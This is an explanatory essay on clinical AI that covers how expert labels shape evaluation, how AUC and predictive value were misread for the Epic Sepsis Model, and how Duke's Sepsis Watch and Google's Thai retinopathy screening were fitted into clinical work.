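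The new labels are imperfect too, since a count of chronic conditions can miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. Blood pressure and laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The tests with the manufacturer used past records, so they show that patients were ranked more fairly, but not that their health improved.

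### Experts who judged the labels

In these cases, the people who understood the labels' weaknesses had little say, but experts were in charge at the US hospital described in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021). Radiologists with management duties were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools that analysed medical images. Lebovitz and colleagues studied the hospital for eleven months in 2019 and observed 31 of the radiologists' evaluation meetings.

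The radiologists first looked at the five tools' published accuracy scores, which were high, and then asked who had labelled the images. One radiologist said she would trust a tool for estimating children's bone age more if the labels came from experienced paediatric radiologists than from college students. Once they were satisfied with both the scores and the labels, they tried the tools on the hospital's own patients. All five disappointed them, including one for outlining brain tumours that included half the scalp in its outline.

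The evaluators only then asked how the labels had been made. In the study behind a mammogram tool, radiologists had looked at only the current images, so that they and the AI would have the same information. In practice, radiologists compare new images with earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. The evaluators also came to doubt their own profession's answers. Radiologists often disagree about bone age, for example, and no later test shows who was right.

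The disappointing trials are weak evidence that the tools were inaccurate. The hospital mostly judged the tools against the opinions of one or two of its own radiologists, who, as one evaluator suggested, may have followed different standards from the people who made the original labels. The trials do show that an answer considered correct at one hospital may be considered wrong at another, even when experts supply the reference answers at both.

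Unlike the scheduling clerks, these experts could change a label they disagreed with. For a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, they reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", and this changed which patients went first. They went ahead with this tool because a radiologist would still read every image and the department's chair had approved it. They also continued with the bone age and tumour tools because they thought the existing methods were poor. The two breast cancer tools had no such clear benefit, and their future remained uncertain.

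This case complicates the lesson from the operating rooms. These evaluators were experts in radiology and had the authority to ask anything, but they asked how the labels were made only after seeing bad results. Clerks invited to a design meeting might also have approved the same-day limit, and remembered the man with the plane only when the tool produced a bad schedule. Showing experts real cases early may matter as much as inviting them. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues did this when defining animal diseases. A vet reviewed cases the current definition had mislabelled, the data scientist revised the definition, and they repeated this 20 to 30 times. They stopped when the definition covered the main features of the disease, accepting that about a tenth of the labels might still be wrong.

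### Where requirements and data change hands

In many companies, the people who choose the goal, collect the data and train the model belong to different teams, which makes such repeated checking harder. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations about this. Their study predates the spread of general-purpose AI models, which have since changed how teams build products, but the 2023 interviews show that working with somebody else's records is still a problem.

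Thirteen of the organisations built a model first and designed a product around it later, and they tended to neglect what users needed. Another thirteen started with a product and added a model, and they tended to promise things that no model could do. One project manager wanted to claim that a product had no false positives. In both groups, the people training the model often received a vague goal and a demand for accuracy. Only two participants reported receiving any fairness requirement.

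The most frequent complaints were about training data. One team received a spreadsheet with 50 rows and had to build a model from it. A member of that team wished for a week or two with one person who understood the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

Some of these problems were misunderstandings. Data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy, while software engineers took it to mean speed. Several labelling companies received the same unclear instructions and disagreed widely about the labels. Clearer guidelines, training for the labellers and a check on how often they agree would help.

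Other problems arose because teams lacked the authority to demand what they needed. One team asked the colleagues who ran its company's data warehouse for data. They may have fully understood the request, but they gave little help because the team could not easily show that its project would make money.

Nahar and colleagues found that teams that hired their own labellers were noticeably more satisfied than teams that depended on other people's data. The hiring teams could set the terms because they paid for the work, yet they still reported vague instructions and hidden assumptions. Their bargaining power seems to have solved the problem of getting data, but not of explaining what the data should contain. The comparison is informal, and Nahar and colleagues interviewed no clients, no dedicated data specialists and few managers. People in those roles might describe these exchanges differently.

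A hospital could separate the two causes more directly by showing the clerks a month of schedules from a draft of the tool and recording each objection. The developers would then restate every objection in their own words, and the clerks would say whether the restatement was right. If the developers restated an objection correctly and could have fixed the problem easily but didn't, the clerks lacked the standing to change the tool.

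## How modellers and clinicians read the same accuracy figure

Developers usually supply an accuracy figure with a trained model. Researchers use these figures to compare models, but a hospital has to use them to decide whether to buy the model, how many alerts its staff can handle and what a nurse should do when an alert appears. The practical meaning of a figure can change a lot between these uses. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals have installed.

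Epic Systems sells medical records software to hospitals. It released the first version of the model, developed with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, in 2018, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and an alert appears if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### Four measures of accuracy

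Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 400 of them, or 4 percent, develop sepsis. These numbers and the alarm's success rates below are invented.

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with a condition whom the alarm flags. At a sensitivity of 60 percent, the alarm flags 240 of the 400 patients with the condition and misses 160. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the alarm does not flag. At a specificity of 90 percent, it does not flag 8,640 of the other 9,600 patients and wrongly flags 960.

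A nurse who sees an alert needs to know something else, which is how likely the alert is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, and here it is 240 out of 1,200, or 20 percent. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. The top of the fraction is the true alerts and the bottom is all alerts. For this hospital, the formula gives (0.60 × 0.04) ÷ (0.60 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.96) = 0.024 ÷ 0.120 = 0.20.

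If a second hospital installs the same alarm but only 1 percent of its 10,000 patients develop sepsis, the alarm flags 60 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 990 of the others. The predictive value drops to 60 out of 1,050, or less than 6 percent, although the sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

Developers most often report a fourth measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two patients with sepsis score 30 and 10, and two without it score 20 and 5, the patient with sepsis scores higher in three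 of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC does not depend on any one threshold, and it does not change just because a disease is rarer. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it also means that nobody can work out from the AUC alone how often an alert will be right.

### From 0.63 to "63 percent of cases"

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (HealthDay, 2021) reports that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33 percent and its positive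 predictive value 12 percent.

Some publications then misreported the AUC as a different measure. Hospital Pharmacy Europe, a publication for health professionals, wrote that the manufacturer had reported that the model could identify 76 to 83 percent of sepsis cases, but that the new study had found only 63 percent. The study had actually found that the model identified 33 percent. Tech Brew (2021) wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", which doesn't specify what was measured.

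Healthcare IT News reported another figure with the wrong denominator in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all the patients with sepsis. The article described them as 7 percent of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed.

These errors show how easily a reader can mistake an AUC for a sensitivity. A hospital pharmacist who relied on the trade press would have thought the model caught nearly twice as many cases as it did. But journalists made the errors, so they don't show how doctors or hospital managers read the figures.

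### When sepsis begins

Most of the people in this dispute knew what an AUC was, but they still disagreed by up to 20 points. Singh gave two reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. The two groups had therefore measured different things, and Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated its own figure.

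The timing matters because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score. If the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis a few hours later, a test would count the high score as a successful prediction, even though the doctor would have learned nothing from the alert.

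Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by scoring the first version three times on the same 77,582 hospital stays. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a sign of poor circulation) as evidence that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
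|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The bottom row was the relevant one for a doctor who wanted to know whether the model would spot sepsis first, and there the model did no better than chance.

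The Epic model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, and some of this fall probably reflects how hard early prediction is. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it relied partly on clinicians' suspicions.

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The changes seem to have helped. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital system, with the scores hidden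 from staff. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics changed the AUC little or not at all. Excluding those made after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, still far better than chance. The evidence that the first version mostly followed clinicians' suspicions therefore doesn't apply to the second.

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. But the predictive value was lower under the quality-report definition (6.8 percent) than under the research definition (11.4 percent). One likely reason is that far fewer patients met the quality-report definition.

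None of these tests can fully separate the model's performance from the clinicians' judgement, because the research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis that nobody ever suspects, the data label them as not having it, and an alert counts as a false alarm even though these are the patients for whom an alert would be most useful.

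### Counting stays and counting predictions

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of the second version. It covers 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had trained the model on their own data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so an alarm could perform very differently at a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold.

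The system with the highest AUC did not have the most reliable alerts. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and 20 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85 but 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Predictive value rises with prevalence, and sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

These predictive values count each patient once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, only 3 to 5 percent were followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

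*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of counting on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. It uses a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation.

| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the patient's score get high at some point before sepsis? | Given the score now, will sepsis begin within eight hours? |
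| Score for a patient with sepsis | The highest in the eight hours before onset | The highest in the past two hours, checked every hour |
| Score for a patient without sepsis | The highest of the whole stay | The highest in the past two hours, checked every hour |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Two invented patients show how the same scores can produce both sets of figures. The first patient's score is above the threshold for 40 hours, and then sepsis begins. If alerts are counted per stay, this is one true alert. If each hourly prediction is counted separately, the last 8 alerts are true and the first 32 are false, because sepsis was more than eight hours away. The second patient's score is above the threshold for 10 hours, but the patient recovers and goes home. This is one false alert per stay, or 10 per prediction.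 The predictive value is therefore 50 percent per stay but 16 percent (8 out of 50) per prediction.

The AUC falls for related reasons. The first patient's high early scores now count against the model, and the comparison also gets harder. In the Boston data, patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, while those with sepsis stayed for nearly a week. Counting per stay therefore largely compares people who soon went home with people who were seriously ill, and the two are easy to tell apart. An hourly check late in a stay can only compare patients still in hospital, most of whom are ill.

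Both calculations are correct. The count per stay is useful for decisions that staff make once per patient, such as whom to add to a watch list. The count per prediction is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears. Tuttle and colleagues think the per-stay AUC makes models look better than they are, because an evaluator has to know when sepsis began to choose which score to use, and nobody on a ward knows that in advance. But they accept that the per-prediction figure also depends on choices, such as how many hours ahead to look.

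The size of the gap between the two AUCs is less certain. Wong and colleagues found per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour limit, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour limit. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version without local training and averaged the results for each hour after admission, which may explain some of the difference. The results for alerts are much more consistent across the studies, since the 4 percent in Boston is in the middle of the range Wong and colleagues found with a 12-hour limit.

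A time limit can change the result even when everyone counts the same alerts. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the first version of the model in two Houston emergency departments, where it raised alerts in 7,183 visits. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a predictive value of 7.6 percent. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raises the number to 2,253 and the predictive value to 31.4 percent, but in half of those cases the alert came after sepsis had begun.

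Even researchers sometimes repeat such figures without saying what was counted. The 2021 Michigan study gives two figures for how many patients staff would have to evaluate to find one case of sepsis. It is 8 if they respond only to each patient's first alert and count sepsis at any later point in the stay. It is 109 if they respond every time the score is above the threshold and count only sepsis in the next four hours. A 2025 review by Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, *Transforming sepsis management*, lists "~109 alerts per true case" beside the per-stay AUC of 0.63 without mentioning the four-hour limit.

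### The burden of alerts

Whether a model raises too many alerts depends on what it is compared with. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that the first version alerted staff to 27 percent fewer patients than a common older scoring method. The Michigan researchers objected that it raised alerts for almost one patient in five. Both statements can be true, because Epic was comparing the model with older alarms and the researchers were comparing it with the number of patients staff could check.

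An alarm with a low predictive value can still be useful. If a check takes a nurse one minute and sometimes brings treatment forward by hours, 24 false alerts for each true one may be acceptable. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality. They also cite a before-and-after study in which patients with sepsis had 44 percent lower odds of dying after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model, but warn that the study relied on billing codes and may have included milder cases after the change. False alerts can also do harm, by leading to unnecessary antibiotics and teaching staff to ignore the alarm.

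Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. In the Boston data, the same rule lowered the per-prediction AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts triggered the mute, leaving the alarm silent just before sepsis began. A hospital that mutes its alarm can't assume that the published accuracy still applies.

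Clinicians can also misread the score itself. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh described the first version's score as the percent chance of sepsis within six hours. The second version's score also runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk, and no threshold they tried gave a predictive value above 50 percent. A doctor used to the first version could badly overestimate the danger when the second gives a 60.

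### Lost meaning or missing tests

Galison's work on trading zones suggested that an exchange fails when the receiver has to act on meaning that the other side left out. The AUC fits this prediction well. Wong and colleagues found that the second version of the model had a higher AUC than the first at every site, and a buyer choosing between them could use that result without knowing much else. But a ward manager deciding how many nurses are needed to respond to alerts has to know the threshold, the prevalence, the time limit and the way of counting, and the AUC includes none of these.

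A rival explanation is that buyers had too little access to the model, or never tested it on their own patients. The model is proprietary, and Singh called for more open-source models that outsiders can check. But the Michigan researchers tested it without seeing inside it, by comparing scores the hospital's software had already stored with the patients' records. Lack of testing is a stronger explanation. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them locally. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A buyer who understood Epic's figure could still have been wrong to expect the same accuracy at another hospital.

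Local testing would have revealed many of these problems, but only to people who asked the right question. A hospital that tested the second version per stay could get an AUC of 0.86, install it and then find that 24 of every 25 alerts were false. It would have had full access to the scores and its own data, but would not have understood what the figure counted. This is the best evidence for the prediction, although it shows only how a hospital could make such a mistake, not that any hospital did.

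Hospitals' experience is consistent with both explanations. The first version sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched it off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Some buyers may have expected this and installed it anyway, because the government judges hospitals on their treatment of sepsis. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could give a purchasing committee the published AUC and ask how many of the next 100 alerts would be correct. A guess of 80 would show that the committee had misunderstood the figure, while a committee that guessed 5 and still bought the model must have had another reason for buying it.

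In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Misunderstanding is an even less likely explanation for this. Switching takes work. Before Dutta and colleagues could test the second version, their hospital system had to match its records to the model's inputs and train the model on about 250,000 encounters. A smaller hospital might know that the second version is better but have nobody to do this work.

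## How a model's output becomes part of clinical work

An alarm helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, so a hospital that installs a model has to decide who sees the score, whom that person tells and what happens next. Two projects that reached patients around the end of 2018 worked this out at different stages. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina spent two and a half years fitting a sepsis alarm into its emergency department before switching it on. Google took an existing eye-screening model to clinics in Thailand, and much of the work of fitting it into the clinics happened after it arrived.

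### From a score to a phone call

Duke's doctors had reason to distrust alarms. An earlier one had shown a pop-up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff dismissed 86 percent of the warnings. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), an account by the team that built Duke's later sepsis system, reports that the front-line doctors who proposed it told the developers to "think beyond detection". The doctors believed that most failures came from poor follow-up after somebody had noticed the sepsis.

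The hospital's records support them. US hospitals have to report how often they complete a "bundle" of treatment steps for sepsis on time. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, covers 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department in the six months to August 2018. Within three hours, 90 percent had a blood culture, 77 percent had a lactate test and 62 percent had antibiotics, but only 51 percent had all three. An earlier warning alone would not have closed that gap, which is why much of the new system, Sepsis Watch, consists of lists for tracking treatment.

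The system collects data from the hospital's records every five minutes. Once an hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A rapid response nurse, whose usual job is to help deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, sees the results on a tablet. A black card means the patient already meets the criteria, and a red card means the risk score is above 60 percent.

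For each black or red card, the nurse calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for that patient in the emergency department. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose sepsis or start treatment. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and makes sure staff complete the steps due at three and six hours.

On an average day, the department had around 200 visits. About 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk. The alarm's predictive value at the red threshold was 20 percent, so only one or two of those seven would develop sepsis. A physician who heard "above 60 percent" might have expected four or five. The designers had replaced the number with colours to make the screen easier to read, which probably also kept some physicians from making that mistake.

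### Trust without an explanation

Nobody could tell the nurses or physicians why a particular card was red. The model is a neural network that combines dozens of changing measurements, and clinical leaders had chosen accuracy over interpretability. Sendak and colleagues defend this choice by noting that doctors already use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. They add that experts do not fully understand what causes sepsis, and that the recommended treatment is largely the same whatever the cause.

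The comparison with laboratory tests is weaker than it looks. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can trust those tests partly because regulators check them. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, so the hospital had to do most of the checking itself.

The system ran silently for three months before launch, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to choose the threshold. The team registered a trial in advance, set up an outside safety board, and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve. They showed hospital leaders statistics, and showed front-line staff the cases of individual patients whom the model had caught or missed. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels, stated the model's purpose and warned against using it in intensive care without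 further evaluation.

Building relationships also took a lot of time. Rapid response nurses had rarely dealt with emergency physicians before, so the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building contacts between them in the four weeks before launch. Doctors and nurses who had helped with the design promoted the system to their colleagues. The lead statisticians had little contact with front-line staff in those weeks, and no presentation used the term "artificial intelligence". Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or four years of one person's work, not counting the students and trainees who helped.

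### What the nurses repaired

Despite all this preparation, some problems appeared only when the tool was in use. Madeleine Clare Elish, an independently funded anthropologist, followed the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins described the results in the report *Repairing Innovation*. According to PS News (2023), their research lasted two years, and one of the main problems they documented was that the tool challenged the established hierarchy between doctors and nurses. A nurse who had never seen the patient now called a senior doctor to ask about a diagnosis the doctor had not made.

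Elish and Watkins call such disruptions breakages, and the work of dealing with them repair. Data & Society, the research institute that published their report, gives examples of how nurses did this work. They used their knowledge of the team's schedules, gauged physicians' moods by asking how they were, and drew on their own clinical experience. In its summary, the institute says this work was often hidden and undervalued, although the system depended on it.

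*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) gives the nurses' own, more detailed account of the work, drawn from interviews with eight of them and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. Nurses avoided calling just before a change of shift and saved up several patients from one area for a single call. Many opened the patient's chart first, which the designers had not asked them to do. One nurse would mention the tests a physician had already ordered, to show that "this is not like, a cold call".

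Physicians sometimes asked why a patient who did not look ill was high risk. The model gave the nurse no answer beyond the colour of the card, but the nurse could point to information in the patient's chart. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a model's output may not, and that connecting the two takes considerable work, most of which nurses did at Duke.

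Some of this labour worked against the purpose of the alarm. Nurses felt uncomfortable calling about a patient with few test results, so they sometimes waited for more to arrive. Each wait used up some of the early warning time, which was the model's main advantage.

The physicians were less enthusiastic than the nurses. They found the calls disruptive, and one said at least two patients had gone to intensive care without any call. Another complained that ordering a blood culture reliably produced a call an hour later, about an infection the physician was already considering. This is plausible because the model's inputs include actions doctors take when they suspect sepsis, and the hospital's criteria for sepsis require a blood culture order, so the order itself could turn a card black. Doctors would then have received some alerts for sepsis they already suspected, as they did with the first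 version of the Epic Sepsis Model.

Fear of blame also affected the first calls. One nurse recalled physicians asking who was calling and whether the call was about a lawsuit, because they worried about malpractice claims if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. Explaining the programme helped clear up confusion about its purpose but could not remove the legal risk, so a physician who understood the alarm might still have worried about a record of the call.

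The hospital could act on these complaints because a committee of nursing, medical and technical leaders met monthly and could change the workflow. At first, nurses asked the charge nurse, who managed incoming patients, to pass on messages about treatment. When this proved unreliable, the committee had the nurses call the bedside nurse directly. After Sandhu's interviews, the hospital also stopped requiring a call when a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treating it.

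Elish and Watkins conclude from the Duke case that disruptive innovation "will always require corresponding repair work", in a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. One hospital is too little evidence for "always", but the evidence that nurses did such work at Duke is strong, because the ethnography, Sandhu's interviews and the builders' own account all describe it. These sources are not fully independent. Elish co-wrote both of the team's papers, four of Sandhu's fifteen interviewees had helped to design the programme, and five of Sandhu's co-authors are named as inventors of the model.

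### Whether patients got better care

The evidence about treatment is much weaker. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle since the launch, but it gives no figures or comparison group.

The claim probably refers to the official figures the hospital reports to the government, which come from a sample of patient charts. It cannot refer to the measure in the team's own baseline, because doubling 51 percent would give more than 100 percent. Even if the official figures did double, the alarm may not have been the reason. Nurses received training on sepsis, managers began sending staff weekly reports on their performance, and the government was preparing to publish hospitals' results. Any of these could have improved treatment without a model.

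The registered trial would not have separated these causes either, because it compared patients before and after the launch at one hospital. The team decided against randomising, partly because staff trained to use the system might also have changed how they treated the comparison patients.

Later reviews have overstated the evidence. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, repeat the claim about doubling and attribute it to the team's implementation study, which contains only figures from before the launch. Riahi, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) go further in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, saying that the system improved treatment. They support this with the figures of 62 percent for antibiotics and 90 percent for blood cultures, which they correctly describe as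 results from before the system existed.

There is better evidence that the model itself works elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on the records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health in Ohio and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows that the alarm might still perform very differently across sites in use. With the threshold at each site set to give a predictive value of 20 percent, the model caught 76 percent of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27 percent at a small one without a hospital attached, even though the small department had the highest AUC of the four.

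The Summa study used old records, so it sent no alerts and tested the model without the nurses, the phone calls or the committee. Its workload estimates are also hard to use, because the earlier version gives both 7 and 29 alerts a day for the largest department at a predictive value of 20 percent. One nurse could easily handle 7 alerts, but 29 might need extra staff. Several members of the research team worked at Duke or at Cohere Med, the company that licensed the model, so a test by people with no stake in it would be useful.

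### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Thailand had a national screening programme but few specialists to read the images. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. The model was meant to read the photographs and give a result during the same visit.

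In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had tested the model on 25,326 images from the Thai programme. It detected 97 percent of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74 percent for the programme's human graders. But the test included only images clear enough to grade, so it could not show how many of a clinic's photographs the system would reject.

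For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues at Google conducted interviews and watched nurses use the system at eleven clinics. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the system, and it rejected 21 percent as too poor to grade.

Lighting was one reason. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes it easier to photograph the back of the eye, but only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses also had long queues and little time to retake pictures. Some were frustrated when the system rejected a slightly blurred image that they felt able to read themselves.

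The system also needed an internet connection to send each image away for analysis. At clinics with slow connections, an upload took 60 to 90 seconds. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

For patients, the most serious consequence of a rejected image was the trip it could require. Under the study's original rules, anyone whose photograph the system could not grade had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital. The trip could cost a patient with healthy eyes a day's wages. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason, and one estimated that 40 to 50 percent declined because they expected to be sent to the hospital.

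A cautious rule about image quality therefore also determined which patients had to travel to the hospital. Rejecting an unclear photograph is sensible if the only concern is that the model might misread it. The nurses knew how far away the hospital was, so they could see a burden on patients that the accuracy figures did not measure.

Google's team and its Thai partners changed the rule so that specialists would look at a rejected image together with the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) also describes design workshops with nurses, camera operators and eye specialists at the clinics due to receive the system next.

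A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, while specialists reading the same images detected 85 percent. Each wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the patients without such disease. So the model could read usable photographs well despite the early trouble in the clinics. However, the study began before Google's team had learned from the first clinics, and its accuracy figures don't measure whether the new referral rule or the workshops made screening easier for patients.

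### What separated the two projects

Duke consulted its clinicians before there was anything to install. The clinicians chose the problem, the department and the threshold, and two of the nurses who would use the application reviewed several versions of it. Beede and colleagues also talked to Thai nurses about their expectations before the system arrived, but by then the model and its standard for images existed. Running a few days of ordinary clinic photographs through the system in advance would probably have revealed the rejection rate.

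Despite early consultation, the charge nurses, the unwanted calls and the fear of lawsuits all surprised Duke after launch. The hospital's clearer advantage was that people with authority over the emergency department met every month to hear about such problems and could change the routine within weeks. Thai nurses saw their problems just as quickly, but they could not change the referral rule, the image standard or the internet connection. They could only influence whether a patient joined the study, and some used that influence.

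A nurse at Duke took an uncertain result to a physician, who could examine the patient within minutes and easily dismiss the warning, whereas a nurse in Thailand took it to the patient, who had no way to check it and might have to pay for the trip. Once specialists in the Thai project began to review rejected images, they could check uncertain results before these reached the patient, much as the physicians did at Duke.

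Misunderstanding explains only part of the difficulties in Thailand. The developers seem not to have appreciated how a bright room or a distant hospital would affect their design, and the nurses could have told them. But even if everyone had understood the problem of slow connections, the clinic would still have needed a better network.

The two projects differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that early consultation caused the better result. Duke was a wealthy hospital building a tool for its own staff, with a records system that had cost $700 million. Google was an outside company working with eleven clinics that had much less money and equipment. A missed case of sepsis can kill within hours, whereas retinopathy usually develops over years, so staff had different reasons to put up with an awkward tool. It also isn't certain that Duke had the better result, because its main claim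 of success is a single sentence without numbers, while Google's Thai project has published measurements of accuracy in actual use.

Other hospitals have reported good results with simpler arrangements. Amusa and colleagues describe a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, that sends alerts to nurses through the ordinary records system. After its introduction, deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, though this too was a before-and-after comparison. A fairer test of consultation would introduce one tool at a dozen similar clinics with equal budgets. Half would get three months of joint design with the nurses before installation, and half would get the same help afterwards.

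### Fluency or standing

The Duke nurses worked between a model and a group of doctors and made each useful to the other, but they lacked interactional expertise in machine learning, meaning fluency in the field's technical talk. They told Sandhu that they could not judge whether the model was valid, and they could not explain its scores.

Their expertise was in medicine. Years of critical care had taught them what an emergency physician would want to know about a patient, and the chart review let them show that knowledge. Their medical knowledge was enough because the physician could check the warning at the bedside. Similarly, the geometers and string theorists could compare a number without understanding each other's methods.

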